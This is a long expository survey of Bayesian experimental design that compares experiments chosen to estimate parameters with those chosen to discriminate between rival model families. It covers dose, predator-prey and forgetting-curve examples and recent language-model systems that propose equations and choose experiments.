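Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, distinguish ambiguity about which model is right from the concern that every model is wrong. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, address both with ideas from robust control, a branch of engineering for designing systems that work acceptably even if the engineer's model is somewhat wrong. Their book chapter of the same name treats misspecification as uncertainty about likelihoods and ambiguity as uncertainty about priors. This division differs from that between structure and parameters, since an analyst can be unsure of the prior for either.

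*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) proposes a rule that allows for both concerns. It starts with a list of "structured" models, which have a scientific or economic rationale, and also considers other probability distributions that lack one. The value of an action is

minimum over all distributions p of [average benefit under p + λ × K(p)]

where K(p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to the nearest structured model. The decision-maker imagines the worst distribution, but the second term penalises distributions that are far from every model on the list. A large λ (lambda) expresses confidence that at least one structured model is nearly right.

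If a structured model predicts a benefit that is normal with mean m and variance v, its worst-case value is m − v/(2λ), and the rule uses the lowest such value on the list. In the dose example before any readings, with λ = 1, the worst-case value of the mean effect at half dose is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 under the linear family and 2.5 − 0.125 = 2.375 under the quadratic. A doctor who follows the rule would therefore value a half dose at 2.375, compared with 3.75 under averaging. The value of a full dose falls from 10 to 8.

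The choice of λ matters a great deal. With λ = 0.1, the value of a full dose is −10, so the doctor would refuse it even if it were free. Hansen and Marinacci warn that if a decision-maker considers too many ways for a model to be wrong, the analysis may be of little use.

Rules that ignore probabilities can also disregard good evidence. After the readings of 10 and 4.6, the linear family has a probability of 0.88, and the mean effect of a half dose is 4.93 under the linear family and 2.60 under the quadratic. If a half dose costs 4, averaging favors giving it, with an expected net benefit of about 0.65. Minimax regret favors withholding it, because giving it has a regret of 1.40 if the quadratic family is right, while withholding it has a regret of only 0.93 if the linear family is right. With the same estimated effects, minimax regret would still favor withholding the dose if the linear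 family had a probability of 0.9999.

Rennels and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether policy should be averse to ambiguity because people are. The case for this seems strongest when there is little evidence about the structures and a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with economic damage at temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. It is weaker in the dose example, where a few more half-dose readings would probably settle the question. The emissions study leaves out such learning because its paths are fixed from the start.

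## 2009 to 2026: the two kinds of experiment compared in simulations and laboratories

By the 1970s, statisticians had worked out how to choose such readings, but the calculations were often too long to be practical. To score one possible experiment by its expected information gain, a program has to find each family's marginal likelihood for every result the experiment might give, then do the same for every other possible experiment. The dose example has simple formulas for these quantities, but most scientific models don't. Hainy, Price and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification* that the amount of computation had restricted Box and Hill's information criterion to a limited set of applications, such as simple models with convenient priors. Faster methods have made it practical to compare estimation and discrimination experiments directly,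 mostly in simulations and occasionally with people.

### A weighted sample of parameter values

Sequential Monte Carlo represents what an investigator knows about a family's parameters by a large sample of values, or particles, each with a weight. Moffat, Hainy and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments*, explain how it works. The program draws particles for each family from its prior and gives them equal weights. When a reading arrives, the program multiplies each particle's weight W_j by the probability of the reading at that particle's parameter values θ_j. The sum of the results estimates the probability of the reading under the family as a whole:

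p(new reading | earlier data, S) ≈ Σ W_j · p(new reading | θ_j, S)

This sum is the next factor in the prediction formula for the marginal likelihood, so multiplying the sums together as the data arrive gives the marginal likelihood with almost no extra computation. The program then rescales the weights to add up to one.

Suppose each dose family has just three particles, with s at 8, 10 and 12 and a weight of 1/3 each. The full-dose reading of 10 raises the weight of the middle particle to 0.79 and lowers the other two to about 0.11 each. With these weights, the half-dose reading of 4.6 has a probability density of 0.341 in the linear family and 0.048 in the quadratic, for a Bayes factor of 7.1. All three figures match the exact calculation, although three particles would be much less accurate in a harder problem.

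The weights tend to become more uneven as readings accumulate. Moffat and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, 1/Σ W_j², which falls from 3 to 1.6 after the full-dose reading. When it drops below a threshold, such as half the number of particles, the program copies particles with high weights and discards those with low weights. It then moves the copies by random steps that leave the posterior unchanged. The method occasionally fails for wrong families, because one surprising reading can leave nearly all the weight on a single particle. This is awkward for discrimination experiments, which nearly always involve fitting some wrong families.

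The program can use the same particles to score possible next experiments. For each possible setting and result, it calculates what the weights would become, without running the experiment. In Moffat and colleagues' study, a trial could start with 1 to 300 prey, and the predator could eat from none to all of them, so the program had 45,450 combinations to check for each family before every trial.

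### Sorting simulated data

Sequential Monte Carlo, as used here, requires a formula for the probability of a reading at given parameter values, but some models have no usable formula. For instance, a program can simulate an epidemic even when nobody can calculate how probable a particular epidemic was.

Hainy and colleagues' method needs only simulations. For each candidate experiment, a program simulates many data sets from all the families and labels each with the family that produced it. It then trains a standard classifier, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), to predict the label from the data. The experiment's score is the share of fresh simulated data sets that the classifier mislabels, so the lowest score is best. In the dose example, before any readings, the best possible classifier would be wrong 50% of the time with one full-dose reading and 16% with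 one half-dose reading.

The classifier only has to pick the most probable family, which it can do well even if its probability estimates are crude. For models without a usable formula, it also needs several orders of magnitude fewer simulations than approximate Bayesian computation, an older method that compares simulated data sets with each data set the experiment might produce. Hainy and colleagues used the classifier to plan experiments on epidemics and on bacteria inside immune cells. *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* (Aushev, Putkonen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem for models of human thinking.

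However, an error rate is less sensitive than entropy to differences between experiments. If one family already has a probability of 0.95 and no single result could make another family more probable, every experiment has an error rate of 5%, even though some would reveal more than others. The classifier also has to assign every data set to a listed family, so the error rate in simulations can be low even if the list omits the true family.

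### Predators and prey

Moffat and colleagues' study is a particularly direct comparison of estimation and discrimination experiments. It concerns how the number of prey a predator eats depends on the number available. Ecologists often use one of two equations:

- type II: dN/dτ = −aN / (1 + aT_h N)
- type III: dN/dτ = −aN² / (1 + aT_h N²)

N is the number of prey left at time τ, a is the attack rate, and T_h is the time the predator spends handling each prey item. The choice matters because a type II response destabilises predator and prey populations, while a type III response helps to stabilise them when prey are scarce.

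Moffat and colleagues combined each equation with two models of the noise. In the binomial model, each prey animal has the same chance of being eaten, independently of the others. The beta-binomial model allows more scatter between trials, with an extra parameter that sets how much. They gave the four resulting model families equal prior probabilities.

In each simulated trial, a predator spent 24 hours with the chosen number of prey. Moffat and colleagues took ten sets of true parameter values for each family from an analysis of a real data set, giving 40 settings. For each setting and each method of choosing the number of prey, they ran 30 simulated experiments of 25 trials each. One method chose the numbers at random. The others maximised the expected information gain about the parameters, about the family, or about both together (Borth's total entropy criterion).

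| Criterion | Precision of the parameters | Identifying the family | Numbers of prey chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Best | Poor | Mostly near 1 or 300, with fewer low numbers than for discrimination |
| Discrimination | Poor | Best | Mostly near 1 or 300, but almost all low when the true noise was beta-binomial |
| Total entropy | Marginally behind the best | Marginally behind the best | A mixture of the two patterns |

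Type II was particularly hard to distinguish from type III with the estimation and random designs when both models described the noise correctly. The equations suggest that this is because both consumption rates approach 1/T_h when there are many prey. A trial with 300 prey therefore measures the handling time but provides little information about the type of response, much as a full dose measures s in either dose family. The equations differ when there are few prey, since each animal's risk is constant in type II but falls as prey become scarcer in type III.

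Large numbers of prey were more useful for discriminating between models when the true noise was binomial, probably because extra scatter shows up most clearly in large counts. A few erratic results will reveal extra scatter if it exists, but ruling it out takes trials with enough prey that it would have been obvious.

The total entropy criterion did well partly because both goals favour the ends of the range, so a trial chosen for one often helps the other. The criterion can also switch between goals as the trials proceed. In one illustrative run it chose 299 prey, then 38, 20 and 30, much as it moved from a full dose to a half dose in the dose example. The probability of the true family rose from 0.25 to 0.62 after two trials but fell to 0.47 after four, so the run was still far from identifying that family.

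Sanchez, Daunizeau and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology*, had suggested that it might be impossible to optimise estimation and hypothesis testing at the same time. Strictly speaking, they were right, since the total entropy design was best at neither. But pursuing both goals caused only a small loss here, compared with the large loss from ignoring one of them.

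Moffat and colleagues also compared adaptive designs, which choose each trial after seeing the earlier results, with designs that fixed all 25 trials in advance. The adaptive designs did better for every goal. Some of that advantage may come from the computing methods, because the program for fixed designs approximated the posteriors as normal and had to search over 25 numbers at once.

These results come from simulations in which the true family was always one of the four candidates. The analysis also uses the same prior for the attack rate *a* in both equations, although *a* is a rate per prey animal in type II and per squared number of prey in type III. The same problem arises with a dose in milligrams. Neither point undermines the comparison of the designs, since every design was tested with the same families and priors, but an ecologist with real data would need to consider both.

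### Compromise designs for a drug's effect

Pharmacologists had met the same conflict earlier. Waterhouse, Eccleston and Duffull, in *Optimal Designs For Parameter Estimation And Model Discrimination*, considered two accounts of how a drug's effect depends on its concentration. In the linear model the effect keeps rising in proportion, while in the Emax model it levels off towards a maximum. They found no design that was best for estimating both models and for telling them apart, so they compared four compromises:

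| Method | Efficiency for the linear model | Efficiency for the Emax model | Efficiency for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate both models, ignoring discrimination | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| Fix the T-optimal points, then add points for estimation | 68% | 92% | 90% |
| Maximise a joint criterion | 68% | 98% | 89% |
| Search for designs that do well on all three | over 65% | over 90% | over 85% |

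The method in the top row maximises the product of the determinants of the two information matrices, each raised to the power of one over its number of parameters. It does not take discrimination into account, but its efficiency for discrimination is still 86%. This makes sense because estimating the Emax model requires readings that show how the curve bends, and the bend distinguishes it from a straight line. The joint criterion raises efficiency for discrimination by three percentage points and lowers efficiency for the Emax model by only two.

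The linear model has the largest loss in every row, so the strongest conflict in these compromises is between estimating one family and estimating the other, rather than between estimation and discrimination. An experimenter who is unsure which family is correct has to accept some loss of this kind even if the experiment is not meant to discriminate between the families.

### A discrimination criterion that rewards precise estimates

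A discrimination criterion can also improve parameter estimates without including an explicit term for them. *Performance assessment of the anticipatory approach to optimal experimental design* (Donckels, De Pauw and colleagues, 2012) compared four discrimination criteria on nine models of glucokinase, an enzyme that starts the breakdown of glucose in cells. One criterion was Hunter and Reiner's squared difference between predictions. Another adjusted the difference for measurement noise, and a third, from Buzzi-Ferraris, also allowed for uncertainty about the parameters.

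The remaining criterion, which they call anticipatory, has the same form as Buzzi-Ferraris's:

(gap between predictions)² / (2 × noise variance + parameter variance in family 1 + parameter variance in family 2)

Unlike Buzzi-Ferraris's criterion, the anticipatory criterion calculates the parameter variances as if the proposed experiment had already taken place. An experiment that would reduce these variances therefore makes the denominator smaller and gets a higher score. In the dose example, before any readings are taken, Buzzi-Ferraris's criterion is largest at a dose of 0.41 and the anticipatory one at 0.45, where a reading also measures s a little better.

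Donckels and colleagues simulated data from one of the nine models, starting from five random experiments. The program then chose the starting concentrations of three substances and ten sampling times for each new experiment. They judged each criterion by whether it found the right model, how many experiments it needed, how quickly it eliminated the wrong models, and how precise the final parameter estimates were. They concluded that the anticipatory criterion has clear benefits and may be the best choice in many applications. However, they used their test for rejecting poorly fitting models under ideal conditions, because the true model was again on the list and the simulated noise had known properties.

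### How people forget

Real experiments are a harder test. Psychologists have long disagreed about the shape of the curve that describes forgetting, which falls steeply soon after learning and then levels off. Three of the leading candidates for the probability p of recalling a word after t seconds are:

- power: p = a(t + 1)^(−b)
- exponential: p = ae^(−bt)
- hyperbolic: p = a / (1 + bt)

Cavagnaro, Myung and Pitt argued for choosing the delays adaptively in *Better data with fewer participants and trials* (2009), and tested the idea in simulations. They then tried it on students in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*. In each trial, a student saw six words and had five seconds to rehearse them. The student next read unrelated words aloud, one per second, to prevent further rehearsal, and then typed as many of the original six as possible.

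Each experiment had five stages, each with a different student. Before every stage, a program chose the three delays between 1 and 40 seconds with the highest expected information about which family was right. The student completed nine trials at each delay, for a total of 27, and had 54 chances to recall a word at each delay. Cavagnaro and colleagues ran the experiment four times, with 20 students in total, and shared no data between runs.

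| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Two experiments favoured the power family and two were inconclusive. Sanchez and colleagues propose stopping such an experiment once a model's probability passes 0.95, which happened only in experiment 4. Cavagnaro and colleagues still say the results support the power family much more definitively than any earlier experiment they know of.

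If one family is right for everyone but its parameters may differ between experiments, the four Bayes factors can be multiplied, and the combined odds favor the power family over either rival by more than 200 to 1. Nearly all of this support comes from experiment 4. Without it, the power family would be only about 2.4 times as probable as the exponential, and slightly less probable than the hyperbolic.

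The program picked sensible delays. At the first stage it chose 1, 7 and 12 seconds, because the power family predicted a much steeper drop over that range than its rivals. After the first student's results it chose 1, 11 and 36 seconds in experiment 2, and 1, 9 and 35 in experiment 3. The next two students performed very differently, especially at the longest delay. The probability of the power family rose from 0.58 to 0.91 in experiment 2 but fell from 0.54 to 0.10 in experiment 3.

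Cavagnaro and colleagues suspect that differences between students caused the inconsistency, either by adding noise or because a minority of people forget along a different curve. They recommend testing the same person at every stage. Pooling people can also change the apparent shape of the curve. Suppose everyone forgets exponentially, but the rate b varies between people according to a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers) with shape k and scale 1. The average of e^(−bt) is then exactly (1 + t)^(−k), which is a power curve. So even when data from a mixed group strongly favor the power family, a power curve may describe the group better than it describes any of its members.

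They also expected the choice of prior to matter little, because the data would soon outweigh all but the most extreme priors. That is reasonable for estimating a and b, but it doesn't remove Bartlett's problem with wide priors in model comparison. The problem was less of a risk in these experiments because the priors came from individual results in a 1991 study. A poor prior does less harm in estimation experiments. *Knowing what to know* reports that adaptive design for estimation outperforms other sequential methods even when the prior is misinformed.

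Another limitation is that the best delays depend on which families are being compared. Delays that best separate the power, exponential and hyperbolic families may be poor at separating a power curve from a logarithmic one. Cavagnaro and colleagues therefore recommend the method for confirmatory work, once researchers have narrowed the candidates to a few strong ones. This limitation is a mild form of the problem that Silk and colleagues later found in biological models, where the choice of experiment could determine which wrong model was selected.

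Laboratory evidence is stronger for estimation than for choosing between model families. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) reports two adaptive experiments with 200 participants in total. In one, a program chose questions to measure each person's ability and needed 30–40% fewer than a fixed test. In the other, an adaptive design identified the best of several treatments up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. Neither experiment was designed to distinguish between rival families. A reduction in questions is also easier to demonstrate than a correct choice of family, because nobody knows which forgetting curve is correct.

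### Treating parameter values as rivals

Liu and colleagues use discrimination to help with estimation. In their cell-growth model, changing the cells' conditions can distinguish combinations of division rate r, death rate δ and capacity K that cell counts alone cannot, however many are taken.

The population levels off at K(1 − δ/r). Suppose an experimenter reduces the nutrients so that the capacity K falls by 1,000 cells per square millimetre. With r = 0.45, δ = 0.15 and an initial K of 3,900, the level falls from 2,600 to 1,933. With r = 0.30, no deaths and an initial K of 2,600, it falls from 2,600 to 1,600. The two new levels differ by 333, which is more than 16 times the standard deviation of the measurement noise in the simulations (20).

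Liu and colleagues describe two ways to design such an intervention. The estimation approach works with one model whose parameters are unknown. They fix each parameter in turn at a range of values, refit the others, and record how much worse the best fit becomes. The values that keep the log likelihood within 1.92 of its maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval. A program then adjusts the strength, starting time and duration of the intervention to make the interval as narrow as possible. They prefer this to criteria based on the information matrix, such as D-optimality, because those criteria assume that the log likelihood is roughly parabolic near its peak, which is not true when the data cannot identify the parameters.

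The discrimination approach starts with two or more complete sets of parameter values that fit the existing data. If the likelihood has several peaks, the experimenter can take one set from each. If it has one broad peak, the experimenter can compare the best-fitting set with others near the edge of the confidence region. A program then searches for the intervention that makes the sets' predictions differ most. Because the parameter values are fixed, this is a standard problem in control theory, and the search can include interventions that vary over time in almost any way.

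Liu and colleagues advise using the estimation approach in the first round of experiments and the discrimination approach in later rounds, because discrimination assumes more knowledge of the parameters. Hill, Hunter and Wichern's 1968 scheme uses the opposite order, but Borth's criterion follows the same order as Liu and colleagues in the dose example. Hill and colleagues were choosing among model families, whereas Liu and colleagues mainly want to pin down one model.

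Fixing the parameter values brings back a weakness of Hunter and Reiner's rule. An intervention that separates two chosen sets of values may fail to separate one of them from a third set that fits just as well. Refitting the model after each experiment and choosing new rival sets from those that still fit reduces this risk.

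## 2009 to 2026: programs that propose new families and choose the experiments

Box and Hill, Moffat and colleagues, and Cavagnaro and colleagues all started from a predetermined list of equations. Bayes' rule can move probability between the listed families but can't add a new one, so if the right equation is missing, someone has to notice that every candidate fits badly and think of another. Computer programs can now do this too, and some also choose the next experiment.

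### From searching for equations to writing them

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes an early success, BACON, a 1980s project that rediscovered the forms of well-known laws by looking for ratios, products and differences of measured quantities that stayed constant. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a more flexible search, which evolved formulas to fit recordings of moving objects such as pendulums. Such searches for equations, called symbolic regression, usually work on data that someone has already collected.

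King also helped build Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam expressed rival hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

Language models learn from text and can draw on the equations of many sciences. In 2024 Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman had one write a statistical model as a short program, fit it, criticise the fit and try again. *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark, added the choice of experiments. In its standard test problems, an agent picks the settings of an experiment and a hidden simulator returns a result.

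The first results, from the benchmark's creators, showed no consistent benefit from giving a language model an explicit statistical model to work with, as Yuh and colleagues note. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes the creators' agent, in which the language model wrote one model at a time and then chose the next experiment itself. The agent therefore had no weighted list of rival models and did not calculate which experiment would distinguish them.

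### How Bayesian Model Discovery works

Yuh and colleagues' system, Bayesian Model Discovery, supplies both. The language model only proposes equations, and a separate numerical program does all the fitting and comparing. After the language model has proposed 12 families from a few initial readings, each round has four steps:

1. The numerical program fits every family on the list to all the readings so far. It uses sequential Monte Carlo, which also estimates each family's marginal likelihood.
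2. The language model receives the readings, the families' probabilities and the residuals (the gaps between the readings and each family's predictions), and proposes three new families.
3. The numerical program fits the new families and keeps the 12 with the highest marginal likelihoods, old or new.
4. It then chooses the experiment with the highest joint expected information gain, which by the chain rule is the gain about the family plus the average gain about its parameters.

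Every fifth round, the language model may also ask for up to two discarded families to be reconsidered.

The residuals can show what a model is missing. If a drug's effect climbs and then falls, any curve of the form s·x^p will tend to run too low at middle doses and too high at full dose, which suggests adding a term that reduces the effect. Yuh and colleagues tested the value of this feedback by withholding the residuals, the probabilities or both. On the two benchmarks in this test, the final prediction error was lowest with both kinds of feedback and highest with neither.

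In one run, the initial list of candidate families did not include the true one, 1 − e^(−kx). It was added when there were nine readings, and it ranked first. Another candidate later ranked above it, but it then returned to first place.

Yuh and colleagues tested their system on four benchmarks: ChemBench (the speed of enzyme reactions), BoxingGym, ForceBench (forces and motion) and NewtonBench (altered versions of physical laws). It had the lowest final prediction error on all four. It also found the exact form of the true equation more often than LLM-AutoSciLab, a system described below.

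### What happens when the true family is on the list

A separate test removed the search for families and the choice of experiments, to show how much the numerical program contributes. For each of 217 runs, Yuh and colleagues collected 20 readings at random settings. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, proposed 11 families after seeing the first ten readings, and the researchers added the true one. They then compared four ways of using the same list and readings:

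| Method | Prediction error, relative to the first row | True family chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The language model predicts new readings directly | 1 | – |
| It chooses a family and the parameter values | 0.61 | 79.3% |
| It chooses the family, and the numerical program fits the parameters | 0.37 | 79.3% |
| The numerical program fits every family and picks the one with the highest marginal likelihood | 0.21 | 84.8% |

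Each step cuts the error by about 40%, and together they reduce it by a factor of 4.7. But the improvement in choosing the family came from only two of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | True family chosen by the language model | True family chosen by marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 89 of 90 | 87 of 90 |
| BoxingGym | 5 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| ForceBench | 15 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| NewtonBench | 63 of 70 | 55 of 70 |

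The marginal likelihood helped a lot where the language model was often wrong and did some harm where the model was usually right. The overall percentages weight every run equally, so they mostly reflect ChemBench and NewtonBench. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would give a rise from 64% to 80%.

BoxingGym also shows that better fitting can't make up for the wrong equation. When the numerical program fitted the families the language model had chosen, the error rose from 0.87 to 1.39 times that of direct prediction. Choosing the family by marginal likelihood instead reduced the error to 0.67 times.

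The priors may explain some of the failures. In an earlier test on an enzyme reaction, Yuh and colleagues gave the program the correct equation and 63 readings and had it estimate the constants. The true value of one constant was 50, but the estimates ranged from 11 to 28, and all 27 of the 90% intervals missed it. On ChemBench, the system's usual prior for a positive constant is centred on 1, almost four standard deviations from 50 on a logarithmic scale. A prior this far off distorts the parameter estimates and also lowers the marginal likelihood of the true family.

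### What a growing list adds

The fixed-list test guaranteed that the true family was available. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent was tested without that guarantee on ChemBench's 57 reactions. It has much the same parts as Yuh and colleagues' system, but it requests new families only when the best current one fits badly. Two versions started with the same nine textbook mechanisms, but only one could add proposals from a language model.

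Both versions always predicted well enough to pass on the nine reactions that follow a textbook mechanism. On the other 48, the version with a growing list had a pass rate 40 percentage points higher after 15 readings. This is good evidence that new families help when the original list is incomplete, but it doesn't separate the effect of the initial proposals from that of the later ones.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on an earlier version of these reactions. A conventional Bayesian design method recovered the correct equation in 78% of easy tasks but in none of the hard ones. The LLM-AutoSciLab system, which uses language models to propose mechanisms, recovered it in 56% of easy tasks and 43% of hard ones.

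The three systems are hard to rank from their published results. LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 68% of the laws on NewtonBench in tests by its creators, Kabra and colleagues, but none in tests by Yuh and colleagues. Kabra's team used readings without noise, while Yuh's team used noisy readings, hid the variable names and task descriptions, and judged the equations by its own standard. On ChemBench, Murphy reports a pass rate of 78% for the Model Discovery Agent after 25 readings and 16% for LLM-AutoSciLab, but a pass there requires only accurate predictions. In each case, a team that built one of the systems ran the comparison.

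A program that keeps adding equations can also leave other assumptions fixed. Yuh and colleagues' system searches for equations but takes the type of noise as given for each task. Murphy shows how much this can matter using a simulated nerve cell whose ion channels open and close at random, which makes its electrical activity noisy. The task was to decide whether the cell had a particular extra current. When the cell had fewer than about 1,000 channels, which makes the noise stronger, an analysis that ignored the channels' randomness selected the wrong mechanism with high confidence. Including the randomness in the analysis led to the correct choice at every noise level.

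All these results come from simulations. Yuh and colleagues leave laboratory tests to future work, and Kabra and colleagues point out that their simulations don't fully represent the noise, failures and costs of a real laboratory.

### Choosing experiments for a changing list

Yuh and colleagues compared their joint criterion with its two components and with random experiments. The table shows final prediction errors in one set of runs, relative to those from random experiments. The last row is for a criterion based on information about future readings rather than about families or parameters.

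| Information sought | ChemBench | BoxingGym | ForceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and parameters | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Family only | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Parameters only | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Future readings | – | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The joint criterion did best on all three, while the ranking of its two components varied. Its very large advantage on ForceBench is less certain, because each method started from its own set of proposed families and luck in the proposals may have contributed. In a later comparison on ForceBench, the joint criterion reduced the error faster, but the other methods nearly matched it by the end.

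Murphy uses a simpler score, the disagreement between the families' average predictions:

Σ p(S) · (mean prediction of S − overall mean prediction)² / noise variance

For two families, this score equals p₁p₂ times the squared gap between their predictions, divided by the noise variance. This is Hunter and Reiner's 1965 rule weighted by the families' probabilities, and like the original, it ignores how uncertain each prediction is. In the dose example, before any readings, a half dose scores 1.56, although the exact information gain about the family is only 0.332 nats.

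The advantage of choosing experiments by disagreement is speed, which matters when a program has to search over seven settings at once, as in ChemBench. In a test on 12 of the reactions, this method's prediction error was 13% to 31% of the error with random experiments, depending on how the program estimated marginal likelihoods.

Murphy also tried adding parameter uncertainty to this score and found the combined score less numerically stable. This is consistent with Yuh and colleagues' results because the two joint scores are different. Murphy's adds variances, so a single poorly known parameter can dominate it. Information gain depends on the logarithm of the variance, which limits this effect.

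LLM-AutoSciLab switches between the two aims. While confidence in the leading equation is low, it chooses experiments for which the candidate equations predict different results. Once confidence passes a threshold, it chooses experiments that improve the leading equation's fit. Hill, Hunter and Wichern's 1968 scheme follows the same order but measures confidence differently. LLM-AutoSciLab measures it by refitting the equation to random resamples of the readings and checking whether the results agree.

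This check can catch an equation that depends on a few lucky readings, but a wrong equation can also give stable results. If the program resampled the readings from the lopsided dose experiment, the linear family would give nearly the same wrong estimate of the effect at full dose each time.

The best experiment also depends on how the data will be used. Murphy had a language model predict reaction rates without fitting equations. The model did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those the Model Discovery Agent had chosen to distinguish between equations.

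### When more experiments of the same kind cannot help

A program that stops improving may need a better equation or more informative experiments. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) describe a system in *LLM-IDEA* that tries to determine which. It calculates how much a slight change in each parameter would change each prediction. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, the data can't determine those parameters.

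In the expanded dose equation, y = s·x^p + noise, the full-dose prediction doesn't change with p. At half dose, near s = 10 and p = 1, the prediction stays almost the same if s rises by 1 and p by about 0.14.

The system then checks whether any experiment of the permitted kind could reveal the hidden combination, and reaches one of three verdicts:

- the data are sufficient, so the program should keep searching for a better equation
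- a different experiment of the same kind would help
- no experiment of this kind can help

p falls under the third verdict if the experimenter may give only full doses, and under the second if half doses are also allowed.

Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the check to 62 standard systems of equations with unknown constants. The initial data could determine the constants in 60 of them. One needed an extra starting condition. For the last, an electrical circuit, no permitted experiment would have been enough. They also examined DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark behind ForceBench, and found two problems where the scoring gave top marks for a distinction no permitted experiment could make. All 15 models that predicted the motion accurately in those problems failed the explanation test, compared with 5 of 9 in problems without this flaw.

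In a further trial, Shetty and Braga-Neto applied several criteria to the same sets of candidate experiments. Their own rule gives priority to the experiment that makes the most parameters identifiable. It identified such experiments as reliably as the classical criteria did, but A-optimal design, which minimises the average variance of the estimates, chose experiments that gave more precise estimates.

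This trial measured how well an experiment determines the parameters of a given model. Disagreement between families is a poor guide to that, because the two dose families agree completely at full dose, where a reading is most informative about s. A low score for disagreement in such a trial would not contradict the good results that Murphy and Kabra and colleagues report, because they measured prediction and the recovery of equations when the family was unknown.

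### What prior does a late family deserve?

When a language model proposes a family of equations halfway through a study, the readings it used to form the proposal are also counted as evidence for that family.

The problem affects the priors on the parameters first. In Murphy's system, the language model can set the range of plausible values for each parameter, and Murphy warns that narrowing the range around a good fit inflates the marginal likelihood. Suppose that, after the dose readings of 10 and 4.6, a language model proposes y = s·x^p + noise, with the usual prior on s. This family fits the readings best when p is near 1.12. The table compares two ranges for p, with equal prior probabilities for the new family and the two original ones.

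| Range for p | Density of the reading 4.6 | Probability of the new family | Probability of the linear family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 | 0.131 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1 to 1.3 | 0.358 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The narrower range nearly doubles the new family's probability. That increase would be fair if the range came from prior knowledge of the drug, but not if it came from the readings.

Yuh and colleagues prevent this by having the language model only label each parameter, for example as positive or as able to take either sign. The system then assigns a standard prior to each label, so the language model doesn't choose any numbers. However, a standard prior can be badly wrong, as it was for the constant of 50. The result can also depend on how the language model writes the equation. For example, ax/(b + x) and x/(c + dx) describe the same curves, but standard priors on their parameters can give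 them different marginal likelihoods.

The family itself also needs a prior probability. Yuh and colleagues give each new family the same prior as the others on the list, and Murphy does so by default. Neither system reserves any probability for the catch-all hypothesis that the right family is still missing, so the probabilities of the listed families always add up to one.

Equal prior weights favor a formula that someone wrote to fit the data. The extreme case is MacKay's Sure Thing hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that were observed. A full ChemBench run requests about 100 families, and the list changes a great deal during the run. In 54 earlier, longer runs, none of the original families was still on the list at the end.

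If a language model in effect picked one formula from a thousand equally plausible ones after seeing the data, a fair prior for that formula would be about a thousandth of the total prior for all of them, a penalty of 6.9 nats. Nobody knows the real number of alternatives, but the penalty stays fixed while the evidence grows. If s is known to be 10, each half-dose reading favours the true dose family over the other by about 3.1 nats on average, so three new readings would usually outweigh a penalty of that size. Using the data twice therefore matters most when readings are scarce, as they are in the situations these programs are designed for.

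Murphy found that with only ten readings, LLM-AutoSciLab often chose overly flexible equations, because it scored them on the data used to fit them but scored the others on separate data. Scoring all the equations on the same separate data reduced the error about ninefold.

As a safeguard, Murphy suggests fixing the range of each parameter in advance, based on the mechanism and its physical units, or judging newly proposed ranges only on later readings. Whole families could also be judged only on later readings, with the old readings used just to fit their parameters. But in one of Murphy's tests, on simulated patients with diabetes, the program could run only six experiments per patient, so a family proposed after the fifth could be judged on only one experiment.

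Ignoring the old data entirely can also be too strict. Astronomers had measured the advance of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but the measurement still counted strongly in favour of general relativity, which had no parameters to adjust. When a family is proposed after the data were collected, how much those data should count in its favour depends on how freely its inventor could have fitted the family to them, which is hard to measure when the inventor is a language model. Murphy leaves a systematic study of these priors to future work, and treats the families' weights as guides to prediction rather than calibrated probabilities that a mechanism is true.
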